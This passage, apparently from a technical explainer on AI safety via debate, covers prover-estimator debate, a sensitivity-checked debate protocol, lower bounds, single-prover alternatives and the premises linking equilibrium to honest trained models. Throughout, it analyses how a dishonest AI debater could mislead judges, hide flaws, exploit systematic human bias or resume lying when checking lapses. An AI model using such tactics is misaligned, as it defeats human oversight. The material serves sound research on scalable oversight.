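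Only the opening reward remains. Bob's first probability is also indistinguishable from the truth, so on average the opening reward is about equal to the share of questions Alice answers correctly.

### How the proof constructs Bob

The proof must still show that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large. It fixes Alice's strategy, then constructs Bob's probabilities one level of the debate at a time.

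1. Begin by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose average result on Bob's answers differs noticeably from its result on the true answers.
3. Move his probabilities a small step in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such test remains.

This is a form of gradient descent. With a suitable step size, each correction brings Bob's probabilities closer to the true answers by at least a fixed amount. The initial distance is limited, so the corrections must eventually stop. The finished Bob is a circuit that repeats the corrections in order for each new question, running Alice's strategy whenever a correction needs it. The circuit's size depends on q and the required accuracy, but not on how hard the true answers are to find.

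Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that this procedure "cannot be run". Step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers to the subclaims, which can take exponential time to compute and would make the debate unnecessary if we had them. The finished circuit is small, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. The theorem guarantees that for every dishonest Alice, a good response exists. It doesn't show whether ordinary training, which lacks the true answers to most subclaims, would find one.

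The circuit is also small only when q, the number of subclaims, is small. Its size grows as 2^(3q), because Bob must track a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. For the 99 trials in the table above, the circuit would be far too large to build.

Alice can choose between wide, shallow arguments and narrow, deep ones. Ten levels of majorities of three have as many leaves as five levels of majorities of nine, because 3¹⁰ = 9⁵.

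| Shape of the argument | Leaves | Reward gap | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels, majority of 3 | 59,049 | 1/58 | 512 |
| 5 levels, majority of 9 | 59,049 | 1/19 | 134 million |

The wider argument triples the reward gap, but it makes the bound on the size of Bob's circuit about 260,000 times as large. This bound covers the worst strategy Alice could choose, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the circuit has to be that large. Bob may need far less in particular cases. For the ten factoring intervals, he only has to write ten equal probabilities, which takes hardly any computation.

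### Guarantees on average

The soundness bound holds on average over the training questions. Suppose Alice answers yes to a batch of questions, and yes is correct for 90% of them. If neither debater can tell which answers are wrong, Bob can give a probability of 90% every time. Alice's opening reward, before scaling, is then 0.9 on every question, including those she gets wrong. The reward for a single debate is therefore weak evidence of whether that answer was right, although Alice would get a higher average reward by answering more questions correctly.

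This is enough to give training the right incentive. It is less reassuring for checking one important answer, or for questions that differ from those used in training. Even at equilibrium, Alice may be wrong on a small share of questions, and the theorem allows these to be the most important ones.

The proof also assumes that Bob can use whatever knowledge Alice uses. If Alice had chosen the two primes herself, she could pick the interval with the factor, say that Bob's 90% was too high, and collect a large reward. Irving suggested in the discussion of the protocol that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from, as well as being evenly matched with her.

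Biased judges are another difficulty. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks among them, so she could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Bob could predict the biased verdicts, but these might contradict each other, and he would then lose either for being inconsistent or for disagreeing with the judge. Irving replied that one should first ask whether the answer would be safe if people checked every branch of the argument. If their biases already make that answer unsafe, a debate that reproduces it will not help.

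### Correct arguments that lose

An honest Alice needs stability because a dishonest Bob can otherwise hide his error by spreading it across subclaims. Suppose that the protocol uses ρ = 1.5 and that Alice correctly defends a conclusion with an argument ten levels deep, in which each claim depends on three subclaims all being true. Bob gives her conclusion a probability of zero. In the first round, he says that exactly one of the three subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his earlier zero, but his error on each subclaim is only a third. He divides the error by three again at each later level, and it is 1/59,049 by the time the judge intervenes.

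Alice was right at every step, but the final reward is multiplied by only 58, so she receives about a thousandth of what a stable argument would have earned her. Setting ρ to 3 would restore her guarantee but shrink the reward gap to 1/59,049.

Many good arguments have this form. A mathematical proof fails if a single step is wrong, and so does the claim that a program ran correctly. Such a claim is usually split into the claims that each half is correct, which gives ρ = 2. For a computation of T steps, this takes log₂ T rounds and leaves a reward gap of 1/T. For a million steps, the gap is one in a million, the same as the chance of finding a single bad step by checking one step at random.

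Soundness does not depend on stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. If nobody can find a stable argument for a true answer, Alice loses reward for defending it, but she does not gain by defending a false one. A system trained this way might be unable to argue persuasively for many things it has learned.

An argument can be stable without being provable. It may pass through subclaims that Alice cannot answer, and then she does not know which of Bob's probabilities to challenge. Irving explained in the discussion why the theorem must require both conditions. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem in terms of polynomials, whose value at one point can be computed from their values at many other sets of points. This would supply any amount of supporting evidence for every claim, but Alice would usually have no way to compute it.

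### The error in the 2025 version

In the original protocol, Bob went through the subclaims in order and gave each one a probability that could depend on the earlier answers, rather than giving a joint distribution all at once. After each probability, the protocol drew a random answer with that probability. The definition of stability used the same conditional probabilities and covered only distributions in which Bob's error was below ε for every subclaim after every possible sequence of earlier answers.

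This left out errors that occur together. Suppose again that all three caffeine trials support Alice's claim. Bob gives a 90% probability that the first trial supports it. He says the other two certainly support it if the first does, and certainly don't otherwise. In nine debates out of ten, the random draw for the first trial is "yes" and Bob's probabilities for the other two are then exactly right, so the largest error Alice can see is 10 percentage points.

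Under the 2025 definition, errors of at most 10 points could make the majority wrong at most 2.8% of the time, but Bob's distribution makes it wrong 10% of the time. The definition does not apply to him because his errors are very large after the draw that did not happen. But the completeness proof used the definition whenever the errors were small after the draws that did happen, so it overstated the guarantee for honest Alice.

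In the corrected version, Bob states the whole joint distribution before Alice picks a subclaim. Alice looks at his overall (marginal) probability for each subclaim, which here is 90% for each of the three trials. Stability now has to hold for every joint distribution with those marginal probabilities, including those in which all the trials fail together.

The correction also changed how much a stable argument can limit errors. The 2025 theorem used ρ = 1/2, so errors in the subclaims caused at most half as large an error in the claim above them. With marginal probabilities, ρ cannot be below 1, and errors can grow as they move up the argument. The protocol makes up for this by increasing the rewards each round. The 2025 version multiplied them by 8/ε per round, which is 80 when ε = 0.1, and the corrected version multiplies them by ρ.

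The 2025 version also offered a way to make any checkable argument stable, provided each human judgment has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. Alice can then replace each judgment with a majority vote among those pieces. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* explains that pieces of evidence with low error rates when checked individually can all fail at once if they rely on the same mistaken assumption.

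With the corrected definition, voting does not solve the problem even if the evidence is independent, because Bob can still report a distribution in which the items fail together. For example, suppose a claim requires three things to be true, and each is supported by a majority of three pieces of evidence. Bob can make each majority fail with probability 1.5ε and arrange for only one to fail at a time. The claim then fails with probability 4.5ε, so ρ is 4.5, compared with 3 without the votes. An argument becomes more robust only if its conclusion can still hold when some subclaims are false.

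### Does this solve the obfuscated arguments problem?

When the protocol appeared in 2025, Barnes praised the formal work but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading. Irving agreed and added that experiments would be needed to find out how often the problem arises.

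Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about debate, was less sure. He thought the result should matter a lot to people who had not realised that obfuscation need only threaten completeness. He also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof shows only that a small Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original article with Christiano, which asked how a judge could tell a long, correct argument from a long argument with a hidden flaw. Prover-estimator debate does not tell them apart when every step has to be right. Whichever argument Alice makes, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them, and Alice cannot gain by challenging him. The protocol improves on recursive debate because the dishonest debater no longer wins, but an honest debater with a correct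 argument does not win either.

She also objected that the stability condition excludes too much. As she read the 2025 definition, the error on a claim had to be smaller than the largest error on its subclaims, which ruled out any argument where errors can add up. The corrected definition allows such arguments by assigning them a large ρ, but their reward gap is so small that the practical effect is much the same. Barnes thought the key factor was how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest as it moves down the tree. A less stable argument can still work if it is compact enough. ρᵈ expresses this tradeoff, because a large ρ does little harm when d is small.

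Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that their paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Pfau proposed a way to investigate this. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't settle the question by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

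## Debate with a limit on how sensitive an argument may be

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice whose argument is unstable loses most of her reward, but nobody tells her that instability is the reason. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob checks the stability of every decomposition and wins immediately if one is too unstable. Three of its four authors had also found and corrected the error in prover-estimator debate. Bob no longer gives probabilities. He chooses which subclaim to debate next, as in the older recursive debate, but he draws it at random using a rule he computes from the structure of Alice's argument.

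Everyone agrees in advance on a limit ρ and on how the answers to subclaims determine the answer to a claim. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each round after that has three steps.

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses if these answers don't imply her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. She loses if the result is above ρ.
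3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it.

After d rounds, the judge decides the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

### The 99 papers

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has carried out a project in quantitative social science. Its analysis depends on a statistical assumption, which the judge will accept if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

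Suppose Alice says that 66 of the papers support the assumption. If most of the papers in fact don't, at most 49 support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob has read none of the papers, he can draw one of the 66 at random and have about one chance in four of picking one that she misreported.

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, she could have gained her majority by misreporting a single paper. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

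| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1.98 |

With ρ = 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers to get past Bob's check.

### Fractional block sensitivity

For a majority vote, Bob can simply draw one of the supporting papers, each with the same probability. Other ways of combining subclaims need a more general rule. Call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse her conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero. The *fractional block sensitivity* of her argument is the largest total weight that is possible when no subclaim carries more than 1:

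maximise Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that restricting the weights to whole numbers gives the ordinary block sensitivity. This is the largest number of sensitive blocks, no two of which share a subclaim. In a majority of three true subclaims, every pair is a sensitive block, but any two pairs overlap, so the ordinary block sensitivity is 1. With fractional weights, each of the three pairs can have a weight of ½, for a total of 1.5.

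This is the same 1.5 that measured stability in prover-estimator debate. Each pair's weight here is 1/ε times the probability a dishonest Bob assigned to that pair in that debate.

A maximisation of this kind is a *linear program*, and it has a *dual*, a minimisation with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ is at least 0 and the weights within each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

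*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing and the second, its dual, as hitting. The dual minimizes the total weight on the subclaims while still hitting every block. Bob solves the dual to get the weights tᵢ, then draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σt.

He can give a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 papers that Alice says support the claim, and zero to the other 33. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all the weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9.

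The best weights are often unequal. Suppose Alice's claim that caffeine improves learning requires that the final exam was a valid test and that at least two of three trials found an effect. She says that all four subclaims are true. The exam alone and any pair of trials are each a sensitive block. Bob gives the exam a weight of 1 and each trial ½, for a total of 2.5, so he draws the exam 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. He has a 40% chance of catching Alice whether she lied about the exam or about two trials. Drawing all four with equal probability would catch a lie about the exam only 25% of the time.

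### Why a wrong answer loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ

Suppose Alice begins a round with a wrong answer to the current claim. If her decomposition fails a check, she loses immediately. If it passes, at least one of her answers to the subclaims must be wrong, since correct answers would imply the correct answer to the claim. Reversing all of these wrong answers would correct them and therefore reverse her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block.

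The dual gives that block a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a subclaim that she has answered wrongly. If he does, she begins the next round with a wrong answer too. This holds whatever happened in earlier rounds, so with probability at least (1/ρ)ᵈ she either reaches the judge with a wrong answer or loses before that.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim correctly and each of her decompositions has sensitivity at most ρ. She then passes every check and agrees with the judge about whichever subclaim Bob draws.

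If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, a tree with three levels of subclaims has 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, Alice loses at least one debate in 64 on average if her answer is wrong, and 293 debates would expose the error with 99% probability. She has to answer only 297 subclaims per debate. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree.

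This guarantee gives a wrong answer to any question at least a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of losing, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate is average-case. Bob also follows the same rule against every Alice, so his strategy no longer has to depend on hers. Li and colleagues state that the protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate.

### How much one debate reveals, and what Bob's check costs

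A single debate still reveals very little. For ten levels of majorities of three, ρᵈ is about 58, so a lying Alice may win 57 debates out of 58. But an honest Alice who meets the two conditions never loses, so one loss is conclusive. The number of debates needed to expose a lie is therefore proportional to ρᵈ, whereas in prover-estimator debate it could be proportional to the square of ρᵈ.

This advantage depends on a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge gets a random 2% of the final subclaims wrong, an honest Alice loses 2% of her debates and the liar loses about 3.7%. A single loss then doesn't prove that Alice lied, and reliably distinguishing the two takes many hundreds of debates.

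Bob can play his part without knowing the subject, but he has to solve the linear program. The dual has one constraint for each sensitive block, and q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks, which is 1,023 for ten subclaims and about a million for twenty. Constraints for blocks that contain a smaller sensitive block are redundant, but the example with 66 papers still has about 2.5 quadrillion constraints, one for each set of 17 papers.

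Bob doesn't have to list these sets, because the papers are interchangeable and equal weights are optimal. With an irregular rule, he may have no such shortcut. If the rule can be any logical formula, even deciding whether some change in the answers would reverse the conclusion is NP-hard. Li and colleagues give a running time for the honest Alice but not for Bob's calculation. The protocol is therefore practical when q is small or the rule is simple. This is less restrictive than prover-estimator debate, where the bound on Bob's circuit is 2^(3q).

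Bob cannot win with a false complaint about sensitivity. If an argument is too sensitive, Bob can prove it with at most q blocks and suitable weights. A computer can confirm that each block reverses the conclusion, that the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1, and that the weights of all the blocks add up to more than ρ.

### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues say that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Honesty is dominant for Alice in the textbook sense on any question where she satisfies the two conditions, because she then wins with certainty whatever Bob does.

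Bob's sampling rule does not meet it. Suppose he knows that one of Alice's 66 papers has been retracted. He would win for certain by choosing that paper, but the rule gives him only a 26% chance of catching her. Even without such knowledge, he could do better than the rule if Alice tended to misreport the oldest papers.

Bob's rule is a *maximin strategy*, meaning it gives him the highest chance of exposing a wrong answer that he can guarantee against every possible Alice. In the caffeine example, it guarantees 40%. If he used any other probabilities, he would draw from some sensitive block at most 40% of the time, and Alice could put her lies there. If the debate is repeated often enough and a single loss counts against Alice, the sampling rule exposes a wrong answer almost every time. Bob can then gain very little by departing from it, so the rule is nearly dominant in the repeated game.

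Since the rule requires no knowledge, a short program could play Bob. A trained Bob is useful only if his own judgment is sometimes better than the rule. If he tossed a coin before each debate to decide which of the two to follow, he would keep at least half of the rule's guaranteed chance of catching a lie.

Alice loses her guarantee when the truth has no sturdy argument. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption and that ρ = 4. The correct answer is yes, but if Alice reports the 50 papers truthfully, Bob objects and she always loses. If she claims 66 instead, she misreports 16 papers and wins 76% of one-round debates. She could even deny the assumption by claiming that 66 papers fail to support it, which takes 17 false reports and wins 74% of the time.

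On close questions, a single debate rewards exaggeration, and a wrong answer almost as much. Requiring Alice to win 17 debates in a row would reduce the exaggerator's chance of winning to less than 1%, but the honest Alice would still lose. Li and colleagues write that "on each individual question, honesty is the best policy", but their theorems establish this only for questions where an honest Alice meets the two conditions.

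A higher ρ would allow more honest arguments but make lies harder to catch. Mathematical proofs and the factoring argument both require every subclaim to be true, so their sensitivity is q. With q = 10, any ρ below 10 excludes both. At ρ = 10, Bob accepts both, but he must again guess where the false interval is, as in recursive debate.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of queries to the human-judgment oracle. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into one checker that sees the whole tree. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, this checker needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to decide reliably whether the original claim is true.

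Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, and the checker asks about 20 of the 99. However it chooses them, at least one of the 50 has at most a 40% chance of being among them. Suppose a second judge agrees with the first about everything except that paper. The claim is then true according to one judge and false according to the other, but the checker gets the same answers from both at least 60% of the time. To be right at least 90% of the time with either judge, it has to ask about at least 40 papers.

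For a deeper tree, the proof repeats this choice at every level. At the top, it chooses a sensitive block that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's queries. Within each subclaim of that block, it chooses another block that receives at most 1/ρ of the queries made there, and so on. After d levels, this gives a set of leaves that receives at most a ρ⁻ᵈ fraction of the queries, and changing those leaves changes the answer to the original claim. If the checker makes m queries, it detects the difference between the two judges with probability at most mρ⁻ᵈ.

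The protocol needs about ρᵈ debates with one human judgment each, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues call it *instance optimal* because their lower bound applies to each tree separately, so no method that relies on the same kind of queries can be much faster on any tree. An ordinary lower bound shows only that some question in a class is hard, and others may be much easier.

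The bound depends on three conditions. Each leaf must require a different query, since one query could otherwise settle many leaves. The bound also covers only the checking of a fixed tree. A judge who can run a primality test can learn that x has a factor without asking about any of Alice's intervals, however many queries it would take to check her tree. Finally, the checker must be able to learn about human judgment only by querying it. A real Bob may have learned during training which kinds of subclaims are usually false, in which case the bound does not apply to him.

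### Human judgment as a black box

The proof could introduce a second judge because the oracle is a *black box*, meaning that its answers to some questions give the checker no information about its answers to others. If the checker had the judge's program, only one judge would be possible, and the argument would fail.

In 1992, Adi Shamir published the theorem that interactive proofs with a single prover can settle every problem in PSPACE. Theorists write it as IP = PSPACE, where *IP* is the class of problems that such proofs can settle. With ordinary programs, one untrusted prover can therefore establish everything that two debaters with unlimited computation can.

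His proof uses *arithmetization*, which turns logical formulas into polynomials. Polynomials help expose lies. Suppose we write Alice's 50 answers as ones and zeros and draw a polynomial of degree at most 49 through them, at the points 1 to 50, then do the same for the true answers. If even one answer differs, the two polynomials agree at no more than 49 points. If the arithmetic has about a million possible values, a verifier who compares the polynomials at a random point finds a difference more than 99.99% of the time. Checking one random answer would find a single lie only 2% of the time.

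The verifier needs the value of the true polynomial at that random point. When a formula produces the answers, the verifier can calculate this value by replacing "x and y" with x × y and "not x" with 1 − x, which work for any numbers. But a person can only say whether an existing paper, such as paper 12, supports an assumption, and a random point such as 731,204 doesn't correspond to any paper.

In complexity theory, a result *relativizes* if it stays true when everyone involved has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

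According to *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026), Hirahara, Lu and Ren showed that IP = PSPACE still holds with any oracle in PSPACE, meaning one that a program can compute with polynomial memory. If the brain is a kind of computer, human judgment may be such an oracle. But the verifier would need the program, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

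Even with the program, the prover may still need too much computation. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an interactive proof in which the prover's time is polynomial in the length T of the original computation and the verifier's is polynomial in the length n of the question, but only for T up to n^(O(log n)). PSPACE computations can take exponentially many steps, which is far more.

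### What a single prover needs instead

In their work on avoiding debate, Chen, Kalai and Xi replace the second debater with one of two assumptions. Either the computation is robust in the sense described earlier, where ε is the fraction of the oracle's answers that can change without affecting the output, or the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The table gives the approximate number of oracle queries, leaving out logarithmic factors and the extra queries needed to make errors rarer.

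| Assumption | Dishonest prover's computation | Verifier's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | 1/ε |
| Robust, with k stages of questions that depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | k/ε |
| Robust, with questions of either kind | Polynomial time | 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial time | 1 |

The protocol in the third row relies on cryptography, so it is secure only against a prover who cannot break it.

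1. Alice runs the computation and sends a short fingerprint of all her questions to the oracle and its answers.
2. She proves that she has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads the computation to her conclusion.
3. The verifier chooses 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss the errors is at most 14%. If fewer are wrong, her conclusion is still correct because the argument is robust.

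For a low-degree oracle, Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point and checks that the two match there, using a single oracle query. This could work for a database, since a standard method extends any database to such a polynomial. It does not apply to human judgment, because the oracle must also answer at points that don't correspond to any ordinary question.

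Robustness is a more natural assumption about people, and Chen and colleagues suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But it has to hold for every input, including close votes. If 49 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice can report 50 by lying about one paper, and checking one of the 99 at random would catch her only about 1% of the time. A majority vote that may be this close is therefore not robust, so the single-prover theorem doesn't cover it. In the protocol with a sensitivity check, only the answers that Alice reports have to be robust, and she loses immediately if she reports 50.

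Li and colleagues point out that robustness implies a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, but they consider the two approaches incomparable. In a single-prover protocol, the verifier must have a short description of the whole computation from the start. In the debate, Alice can invent the decomposition as she goes, provided people can confirm that each split is valid. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

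## What the equilibrium theorems leave for training to do

An equilibrium theorem identifies the strategy that earns the highest reward, and training then has to produce a model that follows it. The inference from "honesty is an equilibrium" to "the trained debaters are honest" needs at least five premises.

1. The judge answers the simple questions at the end of a debate correctly.
2. Honest play wins at equilibrium.
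3. Play that is close to equilibrium is honest too.
4. Training brings the debaters that close.
5. During training, the debaters try the strategies that would earn them more.

The theorems prove premise 2 under various conditions and assume premise 1 by modeling human judgment as an oracle. A theorem covers premise 3 only for prover-estimator debate, and no theorem covers premises 4 or 5.

### Premise 1: the judge is accurate

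A judge can reason well from what the debaters present and still be wrong, because a debate ends before the judge has heard every relevant fact. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a model they call feature debate. Both debaters know a long list of facts, and the judge knows only how likely each combination of facts is. Each debater announces an answer between 0 and 1. They take turns revealing facts, which they cannot fake, until each has revealed N. The judge updates on these facts correctly but ignores that the debaters selected them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

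If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on at most N, either debater can reveal all the relevant facts, and the correct answer wins under optimal play. With N + 1 relevant facts, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a program works only if all ten of its modules work. The judge gives each module a 50% chance of working, and all ten do work. With seven turns each, the honest debater shows seven working modules while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. Three modules remain unknown, so the judge gives the program a 12.5% chance of working, and a debater who answered 12.5% beats one who gave the correct answer, 100%.

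On other questions, the judge's answer can reverse repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether the number of working modules is odd, and the judge starts out nearly certain that each module fails. Each working module that a debater reveals then switches the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, which favours whoever speaks last. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an alarming fact that has an innocent explanation. If each explanation takes three turns, four such facts use up twelve of the honest debater's turns.

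Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a test. If this changes the result much, the debate is probably far from the truth. The test would detect the swinging judge, but it would miss the program with ten modules, where the judge ends at 12.5% in either order.

Their model gives better results when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, although equal speaking time can still make one-sided evidence look balanced. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether caffeine improves learning. Twelve studies each double the odds in favour, and eight each halve them. All twenty together give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. With five turns each, the two sides cancel out and the judge stays at 50%. With ten turns each, the sceptic runs out of studies after eight and the judge reaches 80%, and it takes twelve turns each to reach 94%.

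These failures arise partly because the model lets debaters reveal individual facts but not make claims that cover many facts. In a recursive debate, Alice could claim that all ten modules work, and Bob would have to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate. The model is therefore most relevant to debates where the judge has to weigh separate considerations.

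Its judge also has no biases, whereas people make mistakes even on simple questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training. Systematic errors persist because training rewards the same mistake every time. In most debates the judge is a model that imitates people, so its imitation must also be free of large systematic errors. Irving and colleagues had suggested taking a majority vote among several judges or giving more weight to the better ones, but voting does not remove a bias that most people share.

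*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) replaces the assumption that the judge is accurate with the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which. Its protocol lets Bob overrule the human answer on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever such set Bob chooses. Irving is not confident that the result carries over to bounded debaters.

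The set of questions on which Bob would overrule the human answer is too large to write down, so a saved copy of Bob represents it. The copy can be asked whether any given question is in the set, and random checks confirm that Bob would overrule human answers rarely enough. Bob would need to have worked out much of the set in advance, which could be very hard.

The fraction ε also depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on only one everyday question in a thousand, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards the questions people get wrong. One could instead count the questions on which trained debaters end their debates, but one would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

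In a comment, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry. The questions about any one topic may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob can overrule all those on that topic, causing a correct Alice to lose. The protocol appears open to this objection because it saves Bob's copy after he has seen the question under debate.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts could sometimes answer the questions again with more time. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. That would set ε to give as much protection as possible without stopping progress, and that level may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

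### Premise 2: honest play wins at equilibrium

The theorems prove that debate gives the same answer as a much longer procedure, in which people judge the end of every branch of the argument. Buhl and colleagues point out that one must separately argue that this procedure finds the truth. It might miss truths that a system knows only as rules of thumb. It might also accept a false conclusion whose key term shifts in meaning. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this second error, though cross-examination does.

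Real arguments may also fail the theorems' conditions in small ways. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that most arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may have to spell out what a question means before gathering evidence, and a mistake there spoils everything that follows. The list also calls for a theorem about honesty rather than correctness. The current theorems do not guarantee that Alice will give her best guess on a question the debaters cannot answer correctly.

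### Premise 3: near-equilibrium play is honest

No trained model will play an exact equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead. But such debaters can still mislead if honesty earns only slightly more reward than lying. For example, if Alice's average reward is 0.500 for telling the truth and 0.499 for lying, she can lie every time and still be within 0.001 of the best possible reward.

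A scoring rule that rewards only winning can also encourage misleading claims. A debater who is behind has reason to take risks, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight, and a misleading claim is one such risk. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could give graded scores instead. A debater would then have reason to avoid a risky move that lowered its average score, even if the move made a win more likely.

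For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove how close to equilibrium is close enough. Suppose Alice leads, Bob responds, and each comes within α of the best average reward available. Alice then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if

α < ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.

If an argument is ten levels deep and each claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, then d = 10 and ρ = 1.5. An honest Alice earns an average of about 1/1.5¹¹, or 1/86. The exponent is 11 rather than 10 because the published protocol also multiplies the rewards by ρ between the opening reward and the first round, which the earlier calculation left out. To guarantee more than 95% correct answers, we set ε = 0.01. Each debater must then come within 0.01/86.5, or about 0.0001, of its best reward, in a game where a single reward can be as large as 1.

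The proof divides the permitted 5% of errors as follows.

| Source of error | Share of wrong answers allowed |
|---|---|
| Questions where honest play fails the theorem's conditions | 2% |
| Bob's limited size | 1% |
| Alice's imperfect training | 1% |
| Bob's imperfect training | 1% |

The allowance for failures of the conditions is smaller than it looks, because each failure can hurt Alice so much. Honest play is allowed to fail the stability condition on only about one question in 8,650, and the same limit applies to the condition that she can answer every subclaim.

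The required accuracy varies greatly with the shape of the argument.

| Shape of the argument | Honest Alice's average reward | Shortfall allowed for more than 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 levels, majority of 9 | 1/34 | 0.0003 |
| 10 levels, majority of 3 | 1/86 | 0.0001 |
| 20 levels, majority of 3 | 1/4,988 | 0.000002 |
| 10 levels, all 3 must be true | 1/177,147 | 0.00000006 |

Even measuring Alice's average reward this precisely could take many debates. Bringing the standard error down to 0.0001 takes about 75 million debates if rewards typically vary by about 1 from debate to debate, and 750,000 if they vary by 0.1.

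The corollary gives a sufficient condition, so debaters who miss the target may still be honest. Other protocols have easier targets. In the debate with a sensitivity check, a wrong answer supported by the same ten-level argument loses at least 1 in 58 debates if Bob follows his sampling rule. If an honest Alice would always win, an Alice whose win rate is within 0.0008 of perfect must be right more than 95% of the time. In doubly-efficient debate, a good Bob beats every wrong answer, so each debater only needs to come within 0.025 of its best reward. But Alice has to write out all 59,049 end points of the argument.

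### Premise 4: training gets that close

Irving and colleagues feared that honest debaters would forget how to expose lies, which would make lying worthwhile again. A slight reduction in Bob's payoff for searching is enough to start this cycle in the earlier game where a lie wins Alice 1 if Bob doesn't search for the flaw and loses her 1 if he does. Suppose searching lowers Bob's payoff by 0.02 because it takes up computation he could use for something else. Searching then benefits Bob only if Alice lies more than 1% of the time, and lying benefits Alice only if Bob searches less than half the time.

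1. At first, Bob usually searches, so Alice learns to tell the truth.
2. When she lies less than 1% of the time, searching costs Bob more than it earns him, and he gradually stops.
3. When he searches less than half the time, Alice starts lying again and wins.
4. Her lies make searching worthwhile again, and Bob has to relearn it.

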